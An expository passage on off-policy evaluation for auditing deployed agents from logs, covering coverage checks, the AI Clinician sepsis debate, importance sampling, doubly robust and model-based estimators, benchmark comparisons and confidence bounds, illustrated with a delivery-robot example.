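*Clustering* sorts situations into groups and compares how often each policy visits each group. For text, this usually means first converting each conversation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar conversations have similar numbers. The groups can be arbitrary. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted hospital patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a treatment policy from them. When they repeated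 the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Li and colleagues instead let a continuous state belong partly to several groups, and they calculate how much error this adds.

*Density models* estimate how probable each situation is under the logging policy, and the auditor flags situations that the deployed policy reaches but to which the model assigns a low probability. A conversation can be improbable just because it is long or oddly worded, so a flag is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that the logs have a gap.

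*Nearest-neighbour* methods find records within a chosen distance of a situation. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, combine this with expert review. They find the records whose removal would most change the estimate and ask experts whether those records are typical. They also check which action the deployed policy would take in the situation that followed each influential record. If no record of a similar situation contains that action, they conclude without consulting an expert that the data cannot be used to evaluate the policy. The check is useful to an auditor who can query the deployed policy but not run it, because it shows where the policy would take an action that the logs do not cover. Passing the check does not rule out other failures.

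Any of these methods can miss a gap when the description of the data is too coarse, as with the yard trips recorded only in daylight. Suppose that 990 of the two-route robot's 1,000 logged yard trips took place by day and 10 at night, while the deployed robot splits its yard trips equally between day and night. Yard trips at night then have a logged share of 0.001 and a deployed share of 0.4, so their weight is 400. Describing the same trips by time of day as well as route raises the mismatch from 6.44 to about 162, reduces the effective sample size from 1,550 to 62, and raises the upper bound on collisions from 0.24% to about 12%.

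Splitting a group can never reduce the mismatch, so coarser groups always make coverage look at least as good. But if every conversation is its own group, no two match and the measure is useless. A group is fine enough if an action's possible outcomes have the same probabilities throughout it, or if both policies encounter its different cases in the same proportions. A cluster labelled "refund requests" would fail this test if the old chatbot could only explain the refund rules while the new one can issue refunds.

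Time steps can also be too coarse. Sun and Tang compared policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, on records split into steps of 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours. Each test used the same 15% of 18,377 intensive-care stays. For policies learned and tested at the same step length, the effective sample size was about 48 with 1-hour steps, 81 with 2-hour steps, 162 with 4-hour steps and 306 with 8-hour steps. They explain that shorter steps give the policy more opportunities to differ from the doctors. Longer steps remove those opportunities from the records without adding patients.

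Grouping logs into fixed time intervals can remove important detail. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined real records of insulin infusions. When a glucose reading and the dose change that followed it fell into the same interval, the usual processing made the dose change appear to come first in over 70% of cases. They then trained insulin-dosing agents on data from 30 simulated patients with diabetes. All the agents trained on four-hour steps did worse than the policy that had produced the data. Evaluation on two-hour or four-hour steps missed this and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. Predictions from the unprocessed data were reasonably accurate.

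### The AI Clinician

An early dispute about coverage also concerned sepsis. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The system had learned from intensive-care records when to give patients fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They reported that its treatments were on average reliably better than the doctors', and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the ones it would have chosen. All the evidence came from patients doctors had treated without the system.

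A few months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and two of his co-authors on the AI Clinician paper, had warned how weak such evidence could be. They trained their own policy on similar records, sorting patients' conditions into 750 clusters and choosing among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. The policy recommended exactly one combination in each cluster, so a patient's record counted only if the doctors' choices had matched every recommendation. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 met this requirement. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, the number was only 167. Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes, but the effective sample size formula based on squared weights gives the same number or a lower one.

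Coverage shrinks this quickly because a patient's treatment has to match the policy at every step of the stay. If doctors followed a policy's advice half the time, independently at each step, only one patient in 8,192 would match it for 13 steps, the average stay in the data. The 25 patients who did match also had unusually short stays, averaging only 3.7 steps. A policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to outperform all the others under one estimator, but the only patients who matched it were those who had received neither, and they were less ill to begin with.

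In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues raised a similar objection to the AI Clinician itself, after finding in their own reconstruction that a policy of giving no drugs often scored better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug score reflected only the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit in the same way, because on average it recommended higher doses of vasopressors than the doctors gave. They had also excluded rare treatments, and in 513 of the 750 states doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

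This is a reasonable answer to the criticism that the system recommended treatments almost nobody had tried. But a 5% chance at a single decision is weak evidence of how many patients matched the policy for a whole stay, and the recommended action was even rarer in the other 237 states. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four-hour steps were coarse and said the system was far from ready for clinical use.

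Small effective samples remained a problem in later work. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of a sedative, reports effective sample sizes of 3 out of 2,531 patients in one group and 8 out of 274 in another, and describes them as too small to evaluate its policy with reasonable certainty. Sun and Tang found that the policies with the smallest effective samples had estimated scores close to 100, the maximum, and that scores fell as the effective sample grew. Someone who chooses the policy with the highest score is therefore likely to get one with almost no evidence behind it. Sun and Tang set minimum effective sample sizes to prevent this, but had to choose them by hand because there is no agreed standard.

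One remedy is to limit where the agent makes recommendations. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* studies treatment for low blood pressure and makes recommendations only where doctors had given similar patients several different treatments. Its policies had effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice.

Logs that cover the recorded variables well can still mislead if an important variable was not recorded. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often withdraw vasopressors because a patient has moved to comfort care, not because the patient has improved. The records do not label this change of purpose, so a recovering patient and a dying one may appear to have received the same treatment decision, and counting similar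 records will not distinguish them.

A model can also do well overall but poorly in the cases where advice matters most. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a different sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. After reweighting the records, the model's estimated value was higher than the doctors' overall. The model compared significantly less well with the doctors for patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments varied widely. In both groups its estimated value was below the doctors', but the estimates were too uncertain to show that it was worse.

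The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 critical-care physicians and had a panel of experts rate the possible treatments. Always following the model's single recommendation would have been optimal in 31.8% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice. The model may have done poorly partly because the records contain fewer close matches for unusual patients, but complex cases are also harder to treat.

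Studies of narrower questions have produced more usable answers. The OVISS study examined when to start one vasopressor and found that starting earlier reduced the odds of death in hospital by 19%, according to CHEST Physician. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care specialist quoted in the article, said the result supports earlier treatment but does not show that reinforcement learning makes such decisions better than clinicians do.

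Few of these systems have been tested directly. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that learned policies from existing records. Three tested their policies in a prospective trial with patients, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on historical data.

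## Reweighting the logs to match the deployed agent

When the logs contain everything the deployed policy does but in the wrong proportions, an auditor can correct the proportions by counting some records more heavily than others. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be the logged share of an item x, such as a trip by a particular route, and q(x) its deployed share. Let f(x) be the quantity of interest, such as 1 for a near-miss and 0 otherwise. The derivation takes three lines:

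1. The deployed policy's average is Σ q(x) f(x), by definition.
2. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns this into Σ p(x) w(x) f(x), where w(x) = q(x) ÷ p(x) is the importance weight.
3. This is an average over the logging policy's distribution, so the average of w(x) f(x) over the logged records estimates it.

The second line needs the support condition, because it divides by p(x).

For the two-route robot, the weights are 0.22 for the corridor and 8 for the yard, as before. The 9 near-misses logged in the corridor therefore count as 2, and the 10 in the yard count as 80. This gives an estimated rate of 82 near-misses per thousand trips, or 8.2%, compared with 1.9% in the log. The estimate is *unbiased*, which means that the figure from any one log may be too high or too low, but the average over many such logs would be right.

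### Estimating behaviours instead of rewards

In most of the literature, f is the reward, the score that a reinforcement-learning agent is trained to maximise. The derivation also works for anything else an auditor can compute from a recorded trip, such as whether the robot overrode a warning. The same tools can therefore estimate the quantities behind an explanation's descriptive claims, such as how often this year's robot overrides proximity warnings.

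The robot also chooses whether to override a warning, so the weights have to account for that choice. Suppose a warning sounds on half of all yard trips and never in the corridor. Last year's robot overrode 10% of warnings, and this year's overrides 30%. The thousand logged trips then contain 50 warnings and 5 overrides, so 0.5% of trips include an override. Weighting by route alone gives 5 × 8 = 40 overrides per thousand trips, or 4%. That would be the rate for a robot that picked routes like this year's but reacted to warnings like last year's. The auditor must also multiply by 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3, so that each logged override counts 24 times. This gives the correct rate of 12% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3).

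The robot's reasons are harder to establish, because no log entry records why it overrode a warning. But a proposed reason usually implies a pattern in how often the robot acts a certain way. If the robot overrides warnings because it is late, overrides should be more common on late trips than on other trips, and an auditor can estimate both rates by reweighting the logs. Even if the estimates show this pattern, another reason may also explain it.

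### Why long runs are difficult

The override example multiplied two ratios because the robot made two choices. A run of T steps has one ratio for every step:

W = [π(a₁|s₁) ÷ b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) ÷ b(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the deployed policy's probability for action a in state s, and b(a|s) is the logging policy's. The environment's probabilities cancel because both policies act in the same environment. An auditor who can query the deployed policy and has the logged probabilities can therefore calculate W without knowing how forklifts move. The estimate is the average of W × f over the logged runs.

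As with the sepsis records, only runs that match a deterministic deployed policy at every step contribute to the estimate, because the weights are multiplied across steps and a single mismatch makes the product zero. If the logging policy chooses the deployed policy's action with probability 0.8 at each step, 0.8²⁰ = 1.2% of 20-step runs match throughout. Out of 10,000 logged runs, that leaves about 115, each with a weight of about 87. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of the deployed policy's runs should appear about once among those 115, and each occurrence adds 0.87 percentage points to the estimate. At 40 steps, only about one logged run in 7,500 matches.

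Policies that choose at random have the same problem in a milder form. If the average squared weight is 1.05 for a single step and the steps are independent, the average squared product of the weights is 2.7 over 20 steps and 131 over 100. Jiang and Li (2016) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of these estimates easily grows exponentially with the length of the run.

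The length of a run may still matter less than how much the two policies differ at each step. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) started from short runs and similar policies, then increased the overall mismatch by the same amount in two ways. Lengthening the runs made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, and making the policies less alike made them about 100 times less accurate.

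### Reducing the variance

The cheapest improvement is to use *per-decision weights*. What the robot does at step 15 cannot affect whether it had a near-miss at step 3, so the near-miss needs only the ratios for steps 1 to 3:

estimate = average over runs of Σₜ W₁:ₜ fₜ

W₁:ₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t, and fₜ is what happened at that step. In the deterministic example, 33% of the logged runs still match at step 5 and 11% at step 10, so the estimate uses far more of the data for early events. The estimate remains unbiased and needs no new assumption, but it doesn't help with an outcome that appears only at the end of the run, such as a late parcel.

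*Self-normalised weights* divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

estimate = Σ w f ÷ Σ w

Self-normalising prevents impossible estimates, such as rates above 100%. Suppose a log has ten trips, two of them in the yard, and both yard trips end in near-misses. Ordinary weighting gives a near-miss rate of 2 × 8 ÷ 10 = 160%. The self-normalised estimate is 16 ÷ 17.8 = 90%, which is still far too high but possible. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) explains that self-normalising introduces some bias, which disappears as the log grows. With few effective records, the bias can be severe. For example, if only one logged run matches a deterministic policy, the self-normalised estimate is that run's outcome.

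Both kinds of weight still multiply ratios over time. *Occupancy weights* avoid this by comparing how often the two policies reach each pair of state and action:

estimate = average over logged steps of w(s, a) f(s, a), where w(s, a) = deployed occupancy ÷ logged occupancy

Two robots may steer slightly differently at every step and still spend the same share of time in each part of the site. The records then need little correction, but the product of the robots' action ratios would vary enormously from run to run.

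Nobody can count the deployed policy's visits to each situation without running it, so estimators of occupancy weights use a balance condition. The policy's visits to a situation must equal the number of runs that start there plus the number of times its actions lead there from other situations. The logs show where runs start and where each action leads, and the auditor can query the policy for its choices. The estimator then searches for weights that make the reweighted logs satisfy this condition.

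This works only if the recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next. It also suits claims about single steps, such as how often the robot overrides a warning. To estimate how often it overrides a second warning after ignoring a first, the auditor would have to include the earlier warning in the state.

A fourth approach drops the weights and *learns a model* from the logs. One version learns to predict the next state and outcome, then runs the deployed policy inside this learned simulator. Another, *fitted Q-evaluation*, learns the expected future total of f directly, and *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) calls it the most straightforward of the methods that do without a simulator. It looks for a function Q that satisfies

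Q(s, a) = expected value of f(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the deployed policy's choice there, and γ is the discount factor. The method starts with Q at zero, fits it to the right-hand side on the logged steps, and repeats. Averaging Q over the starting states and the deployed policy's first actions gives the estimate. If f marks overrides, Q is the expected discounted number of overrides from that point on.

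Fitted Q-evaluation can learn from every logged step, including steps in runs that soon depart from what the deployed policy would do, but the auditor has to trust the model. Suppose the model for the two-route robot gets the corridor right but smooths the yard's near-miss rate from 10% down to 6%. Its estimate is then 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5%. If the smoothing is built into the type of model, the estimate would stay at 5% however many trips the auditor added. As Jiang and Li point out, this kind of bias generally cannot be measured from the data.

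*Doubly robust* estimators start from the model's prediction and use weights to correct its errors:

estimate = average of [V̂(s) + w (f − Q̂(s, a))]

V̂(s) is the model's prediction for the deployed policy in state s, and Q̂(s, a) is its prediction for the action in the log. For the robot, the prediction is 5%. On yard trips, which make up a tenth of the log, the model's predictions are 4 points too low on average. The correction is 0.1 × 8 × 4 = 3.2 points, which brings the estimate to 8.2%.

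The name comes from having two chances to be right. If the model is correct, its errors average zero, and wrong weights do no lasting harm. If the weights are correct, they repair a wrong model. When both are wrong, the estimate is wrong too: a yard weight of 5 instead of 8 would give 7% here. For longer runs, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step, working backwards from the end:

DRₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ (fₜ + γ DRₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

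The auditor must use different runs to fit the model and to correct it, because a model's errors seem smaller on the runs it was fitted to. One solution is to split the logs in two, fit a model to each half, correct each model with the other half, and average the results. In Jiang and Li's tests on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill, the doubly robust estimator beat per-decision weights for all four policies they evaluated. On a sailing problem, self-normalised per-decision weights did as well as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four policies.

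They also proved a limit to such improvements. If the auditor does not assume that the recorded state is complete, and so has to treat every different history as a different situation, there is a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator. The bound includes the squared products of weights, so it too can grow exponentially with the length of the run. A doubly robust estimator with a perfect model reaches the bound in the case they analyse. To do better on long runs, an auditor has to accept some bias or make a further assumption, such as the one that occupancy weights require.

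### When nobody recorded the logging probabilities

Human operators do not write down how likely they were to choose each route, and many software logs omit the probabilities too. Auditors can estimate them from the logs, most simply by counting how often each action occurs in each situation.

Estimated logging probabilities can work better than the true ones because they correct for chance imbalances in a particular log. Suppose the logging policy takes the yard on 10% of trips, but a log of 1,000 trips happens to contain 120 yard trips. With the usual near-miss rates, about 12 of those end in near-misses. The true yard weight of 8 gives an overall estimate of 9.8%, which is too high because the yard is over-represented. An auditor who estimates the logging probability as 0.12 would use a yard weight of 6.7 and, after adjusting the corridor's weight in the same way, get 8.2%.

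Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) show in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* that, for whole-run and per-decision weights, estimating the logging policy's probabilities lowers the variance in large samples. Taking more of the preceding history into account lowers it further, even if the logging policy depended only on the current state, but it also increases bias in small samples. For a doubly robust estimator with a correct model, the extra history does not change the variance, and for occupancy weights it increases the variance. These results assume that the auditor's family of models includes the true logging policy.

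Voloshin and colleagues found that poor estimates of the logging probabilities could make weighted and doubly robust estimators less accurate than a simple learned model. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) reports more accurate per-decision and doubly robust estimates than an earlier benchmark that had to estimate the probabilities, and attributes the improvement to using the true ones. The two benchmarks also evaluated different policies, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, a system that samples its actions at random can easily record the probabilities as it runs, which removes one source of error from any later audit.

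If human drivers crossed the yard only when it was empty, and the logs don't record that check, no method of estimating probabilities from the logs can correct for it. Suppose the yard was empty half the time, with a near-miss rate of 2% when empty and 18% when busy. The new robot crosses whether or not the yard is empty, so its near-miss rate there is 10%. But the rate in the logs is 2%, and reweighting them by route gives an overall rate of 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 2% = 1.8%, instead of the true 8.2%. Schulte and Poupart show that this bias cannot arise if the logging agent and the new one act on the same observations. An auditor should therefore ask what the old operators could see, as well as what they did.

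### How the estimators compare

Researchers can test these estimators in simulators, where they can run the evaluated policy and find out the true answer. Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 estimators in eight environments and found no overall winner. They counted how often each estimator came within 10% of the best one in a test:

| Estimator | Approach | Near the best |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation | Weights and model | 30.0% |
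| Fitted Q-evaluation | Learned model | 23.7% |
| Infinite-horizon estimator | Occupancy weights | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with Q(λ) | Weights and model | 17.3% |
| Q(λ), a multi-step relative of fitted Q-evaluation | Learned model | 15.0% |
| Per-decision, self-normalised weights | Weights | 4.7% |

MAGIC blends estimates that switch from weighting to a learned model at different points in a run. It was near the top more often than any other method, but in only 30% of the tests. Combining weights with a model did worse than the model alone in some random environments and where the policies differed greatly. In Enduro, a racing game with runs of 1,000 steps, none of the learned-model methods convincingly beat a plain average of the logs. For the delivery robot, that would mean doing no better than reporting the logged average of 1.9%.

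*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated robots with continuous actions and no recorded logging probabilities. On one set of tasks, with broad data and policies trained on those data, the rank correlation between estimated and true performance was 0.69. On a second set, with patchier data and policies trained on other data, it was 0.25. An auditor's situation often resembles the second set, since the deployed agent may have learned from data the auditor lacks.

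On the harder tasks, fitted Q-evaluation had the smallest errors, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimation ranked the policies better. Importance sampling was also the only method whose rankings stayed better than chance when a four-legged robot had to navigate a maze. Where fitted Q-evaluation did worse, it greatly overestimated bad policies, and where the learned simulator did worse, it gave all the policies similar scores. Overestimating bad policies is more dangerous in a safety audit because it makes a bad agent look good.

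These estimators were still the standard baselines in 2025. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) generates artificial trajectories with a diffusion model. It compared this method with fitted Q-evaluation, importance sampling, doubly robust estimation and occupancy weights on simulated robots with runs of 768 steps. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) tested its learned simulator against five methods from the benchmark by Fu and colleagues.

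### Choosing without knowing the answer

An auditor has no true answer to compare with, and cannot choose between models of Q in the usual way, by testing which best predicts held-out data. Each record shows only one step, while Q predicts everything that follows under a policy that did not produce the record.

Choosing between candidates for Q by their consistency from one step to the next can favour the wrong one. This check compares each prediction with the recorded outcome plus the candidate's own prediction for the next state, and averages the squared differences. Suppose that beyond a junction the robot finds a forklift half the time and then always has a near-miss, and otherwise never has one. The correct values are 0.5 at the junction, 1 with the forklift and 0 without. The next value always differs from the junction's value by 0.5, so the correct candidate's squared error is 0.25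 at the junction and zero afterwards. A wrong candidate with values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 is off by 0.25 at both steps, so its squared errors add up to only 0.125. Its total is lower because its predictions differ less between the two next states, which reduces the error caused by the environment's randomness.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, propose a better test. A correct candidate makes errors at individual steps, but in any given situation they average out to zero. The test therefore multiplies each candidate's errors by its disagreements with the other candidates, and averages the results. In the forklift example, the wrong candidate is always 0.25 too low when the forklift is there and 0.25 too high when it is not, which is exactly where it disagrees with the correct one. The products do not cancel,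 and the test exposes it.

The experiment covered 220 cases, combining four simulated robots, five levels of data quality and eleven policies. In each case, the selection methods chose among 60 versions of fitted Q-evaluation. The squared-difference method's chosen estimates were wrong by an average of 0.73 of the gap between the values of the best and worst policies. The new tests and an earlier method of the same type did better, but their average errors were still 0.59 to 0.60. If the best and worst values were known, always guessing their midpoint would never give an error above 0.5. Using 16 times as much data for the selection barely changed the errors. Since all the candidates were versions of one estimator, the experiment does not show whether the methods selected poorly or had no good candidates to select.

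In another 44 cases, about one logged run in eleven came from the policy under evaluation, and the average error with the new tests fell to about 0.09. The logs differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that the choice of estimator matters much less than having some logged runs that resemble the deployed policy's.

The older benchmarks give rough guidance on where to start. Voloshin and colleagues recommend per-decision, self-normalised weights for short runs with similar policies, fitted Q-evaluation when the policies differ greatly or the environment is very random, and occupancy weights for long runs with similar policies. They prefer MAGIC when the model is likely to be badly wrong, for example because the record omits part of the situation. The choice also depends on the purpose, since a developer choosing between two versions needs only the right ranking, while an auditor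 reporting a near-miss rate needs an estimate close to the true rate.

Running several estimators that rely on different assumptions also helps. If per-decision weights give 8% and a learned model gives 3%, at least one is wrong, and the auditor should find out why before reporting either figure. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because an unrecorded check by human drivers would bias them all in the same direction.

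Auditors who have logs from several earlier versions can also test an estimator on a case where they already know the answer. They can use it to estimate last year's near-miss rate from the logs of the year before, then compare the estimate with last year's actual rate. An estimator that fails this test is a poor choice for this year's robot, and even one that passes may still fail if this year's robot differs more from its predecessor than last year's did.

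## Putting confidence bounds on the explanation

At the usual rates, a log of 10,000 trips by last year's delivery robot contains 190 near-misses, or 1.9%. An auditor may want to report a limit that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. The standard choice is a one-sided 95% upper bound, which should fall below the true rate in no more than about 5% of logs. For a simple count, the usual formula gives:

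1.9% + 1.645 × √(0.019 × 0.981 ÷ 10,000) = 2.1%

This year's robot has near-misses on 8.2% of trips. The bound is narrow because the log is long, but it is wrong because it allows only for chance variation among last year's trips. Hoeffding's inequality, a more cautious formula explained below, gives 3.1%, which is still well below the true rate. A longer log would move the bound further from that rate, since a million trips would lower it to 1.92%. The auditor has to reweight the log first and then put a bound on the reweighted estimate.

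### Bounding the reweighted rate

After reweighting, a trip without a near-miss counts as 0, a near-miss in the corridor as 0.22 and a near-miss in the yard as 8. The average of these values is the estimate, 8.2%. Their variance, V, is 0.634, and their largest possible value, b, is 8. With n = 10,000 trips and an allowed failure rate δ of 5%, three common methods give very different bounds:

| Method | Amount added to the estimate | Upper bound | What it assumes |
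|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | b √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n) | 18.0% | Independent trips and no value above b |
| Empirical Bernstein | √(2V ln(2/δ) ÷ n) + 7b ln(2/δ) ÷ 3(n − 1) | 11.1% | The same |
| Normal approximation | 1.645 √(V ÷ n) | 9.5% | Independent trips, and enough of them for the average to follow a bell curve |

Hoeffding's bound uses only the range of the values, so it has to allow for values spread as widely as possible between 0 and 8, although 98% of them are zero. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance measured in the log, and its second term covers the risk that this measurement is too low. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, apply this bound to search engines, setting b to the largest reward divided by the smallest logging probability. For the robot, b would be 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, which raises the bound only to 11.2%.

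The first two methods are concentration bounds, which hold for a log of any length but are often too loose to use when the runs are long. In the earlier 20-step example, each matching run had a weight of about 87, so Hoeffding's inequality would add 106 percentage points to the estimate.

The normal approximation gives the tightest bound, but it can fail badly when a few records carry large weights. The deployed robot makes half its yard trips at night. In the log where only 10 of the 1,000 yard trips happened at night, each night trip has a weight of 400. If the near-miss rate at night is also 10%, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten night trips ends in a near-miss. The estimate is then about 4.2% and the normal bound 4.9%, well below the true 8.2%. A bound that should fail in 5% of logs therefore fails in about a third of them. In the same case, the empirical Bernstein bound is 40%,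 which is correct but too loose to be much use.

Because there are only two routes and the weights within each are equal, the auditor can avoid this choice by bounding each route separately. Exact binomial bounds, each with a 2.5% chance of failing, put the near-miss rate below 12.0% in the yard and below 1.23% in the corridor. The overall rate is then at most 0.8 × 12.0% + 0.2 × 1.23%, or about 9.9%. This guaranteed bound is tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound, but the method becomes less useful with more groups.

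### Resampling the log

The *bootstrap* replaces the formulas with simulation. The auditor draws 10,000 trips from the log at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and recalculates the reweighted estimate. The auditor repeats this 2,000 times and takes the value that 95% of the estimates fall below as the upper bound. For the two-route robot, this bound would be close to the normal approximation's 9.5%.

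Bootstrapping is attractive because it works with almost any estimator, including a learned model. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, used it to put 95% lower bounds on performance in two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and steering a point around cliffs. They repeated the experiment on 400 sets of logs for the car and 100 for the cliffs. The bounds from learned models and from doubly robust estimates were wrong about 5% of the time or less, as 95% bounds should be, and they needed less data to approach the true value than bounds from importance sampling alone. With only two recorded runs, the error rate could exceed 5%.

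In the cliff task, one type of learned model could not represent the true movement of the point, and its lower bound stayed too far below the true value as data accumulated. That error was on the safe side, but Hanna and colleagues warn that a wrong model can equally well produce a bound that is too optimistic. They call bootstrap intervals "semi-safe" because the method approximates the allowed error rate without guaranteeing it.

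Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out when the bootstrap is valid for learned models. The log must be long, and each state-action pair that the deployed policy visits must make up more than some fixed minimum share of it. The second condition almost never holds when states or actions are continuous. On Frozen Lake, a small grid game with slippery moves, they built intervals from 200 random data sets and counted how many contained the true value. With fewer than 50 episodes, the intervals contained it far less often than they should have.

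A resample can contain only records already in the log, so if the log holds one record, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. The same problem affects the night trips in a log of 10,000 records. If the log has no night near-miss, no resample will have one either. Kostrikov and Nachum addressed this by adding copies of every record with the reward raised or lowered by a quarter of its standard deviation. On Frozen Lake, this brought the small-sample intervals close to their intended reliability, though they were usually slightly too wide. On simulated robots, it sometimes made the intervals noticeably wider.

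The bounds also depend on what the auditor resamples. Steps within one delivery depend on each other, so 100 deliveries of 100 steps hold much less information than 10,000 independent records. According to *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which cites earlier experiments, resampling single steps can therefore misstate the error. Resampling whole runs avoids the problem but requires complete runs. The paper's method estimates from the log how the environment moves between states, then generates new runs from that model, so it can also use incomplete runs. It gave tighter intervals than the alternatives in most of the paper's simulations. The method is designed for problems with a limited number of distinct states, and it too cannot generate an event that the log never recorded.

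### Bounds from value functions

Weights are a poor basis for a bound when runs are long or nobody recorded the logging probabilities. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, do without them. Instead of estimating a single Q (the expected future total from each state and action), they consider every candidate that the log cannot rule out:

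1. Choose a family of functions broad enough to contain the true Q.
2. For each candidate, calculate its error at every logged step, which is the recorded outcome plus γ times the candidate's value for the next state, minus its value for the current one.
3. Multiply the errors of each pair of steps together, giving more weight to pairs from similar situations, and average the results. Random errors largely cancel in this average, while a consistent error in one kind of situation does not.
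4. Keep the candidates whose average is below a threshold, set so that the true Q passes with high probability.
5. Report the highest and lowest starting values among the candidates that remain.

Suppose the robot at the forklift junction has a near-miss whenever it finds a forklift beyond the junction and never otherwise, and the log shows a forklift on 50 of 100 passes. The 95% interval for the value at the junction is then about 0.40 to 0.60, the range of values compatible with the log.

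Feng and colleagues report tight intervals on several control benchmarks. But the threshold grows with the square of 1 ÷ (1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes it 25 times as large. The guarantee also depends on the first step. If the auditor's family contains only functions that smooth the yard's near-miss rate from 10% to 6%, the true Q is not in the family, and the interval can exclude the true value no matter how long the log is.

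### Intervals for a single run

The intervals so far concern averages over many runs. Someone about to send the robot out may instead want a range for the next delivery, which *conformal prediction* provides. The auditor uses part of the log to train a model that predicts a range of outcomes from the starting situation, and the rest to measure how far actual outcomes fell outside that range. The auditor then weights those misses to match the deployed policy and adjusts the range until it would have contained, say, 90% of the weighted outcomes.

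Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023) prove in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* that, if the weights are right, a new run of the deployed policy will then fall inside the range with at least 90% probability, for a log of any length. If the weights are estimates, the guaranteed probability drops by up to half their average absolute error. For example, if an auditor believes that this year's robot uses the yard on 70% of trips when the true figure is 80%, the weights become 7 and 0.33 instead of 8 and 0.22. Half their average absolute error is 0.1, so the guaranteed probability drops from 90% to 80%.

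The experiment used a simulated shop that decides each day how much stock to order. The intervals were meant to cover 90% of outcomes over runs of 20 or 40 days. An existing type of conformal interval stays centred on the old policy's results, and on 20-day runs it kept its coverage only by growing wider as the policies diverged. The new versions move their centre towards the new policy, which gave better coverage with shorter intervals. A bootstrap method also produced short intervals, but they missed more outcomes as the policies diverged. On 40-day runs, the bootstrap reached 90% coverage only when the policies were nearly identical.

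Weights are still hard to estimate for long runs. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) handles runs with no fixed end by weighting short stretches of the log rather than whole trajectories. It also combines intervals from many random subsamples.

Conformal ranges are easy to misread in an audit. If the outcome is whether a trip has a near-miss, "no near-miss" is a valid 90% prediction for this year's robot because it is right on 91.8% of trips. That doesn't show whether a near-miss rate of 8.2% is acceptable. The guarantee is also an average over starting situations, so a range can be right on nearly every daytime run and wrong on many night runs.

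### Explanations that are not averages

Many explanations make claims of another kind, such as "nine deliveries in ten take less than 12 minutes" or "the deadline matters more to the robot than the forklift's distance". The first is about a quantile, and Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, show how to bound it. They estimate the whole distribution of outcomes rather than its average:

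F(t) = average over logged runs of W × (1 if the outcome is at most t, otherwise 0)

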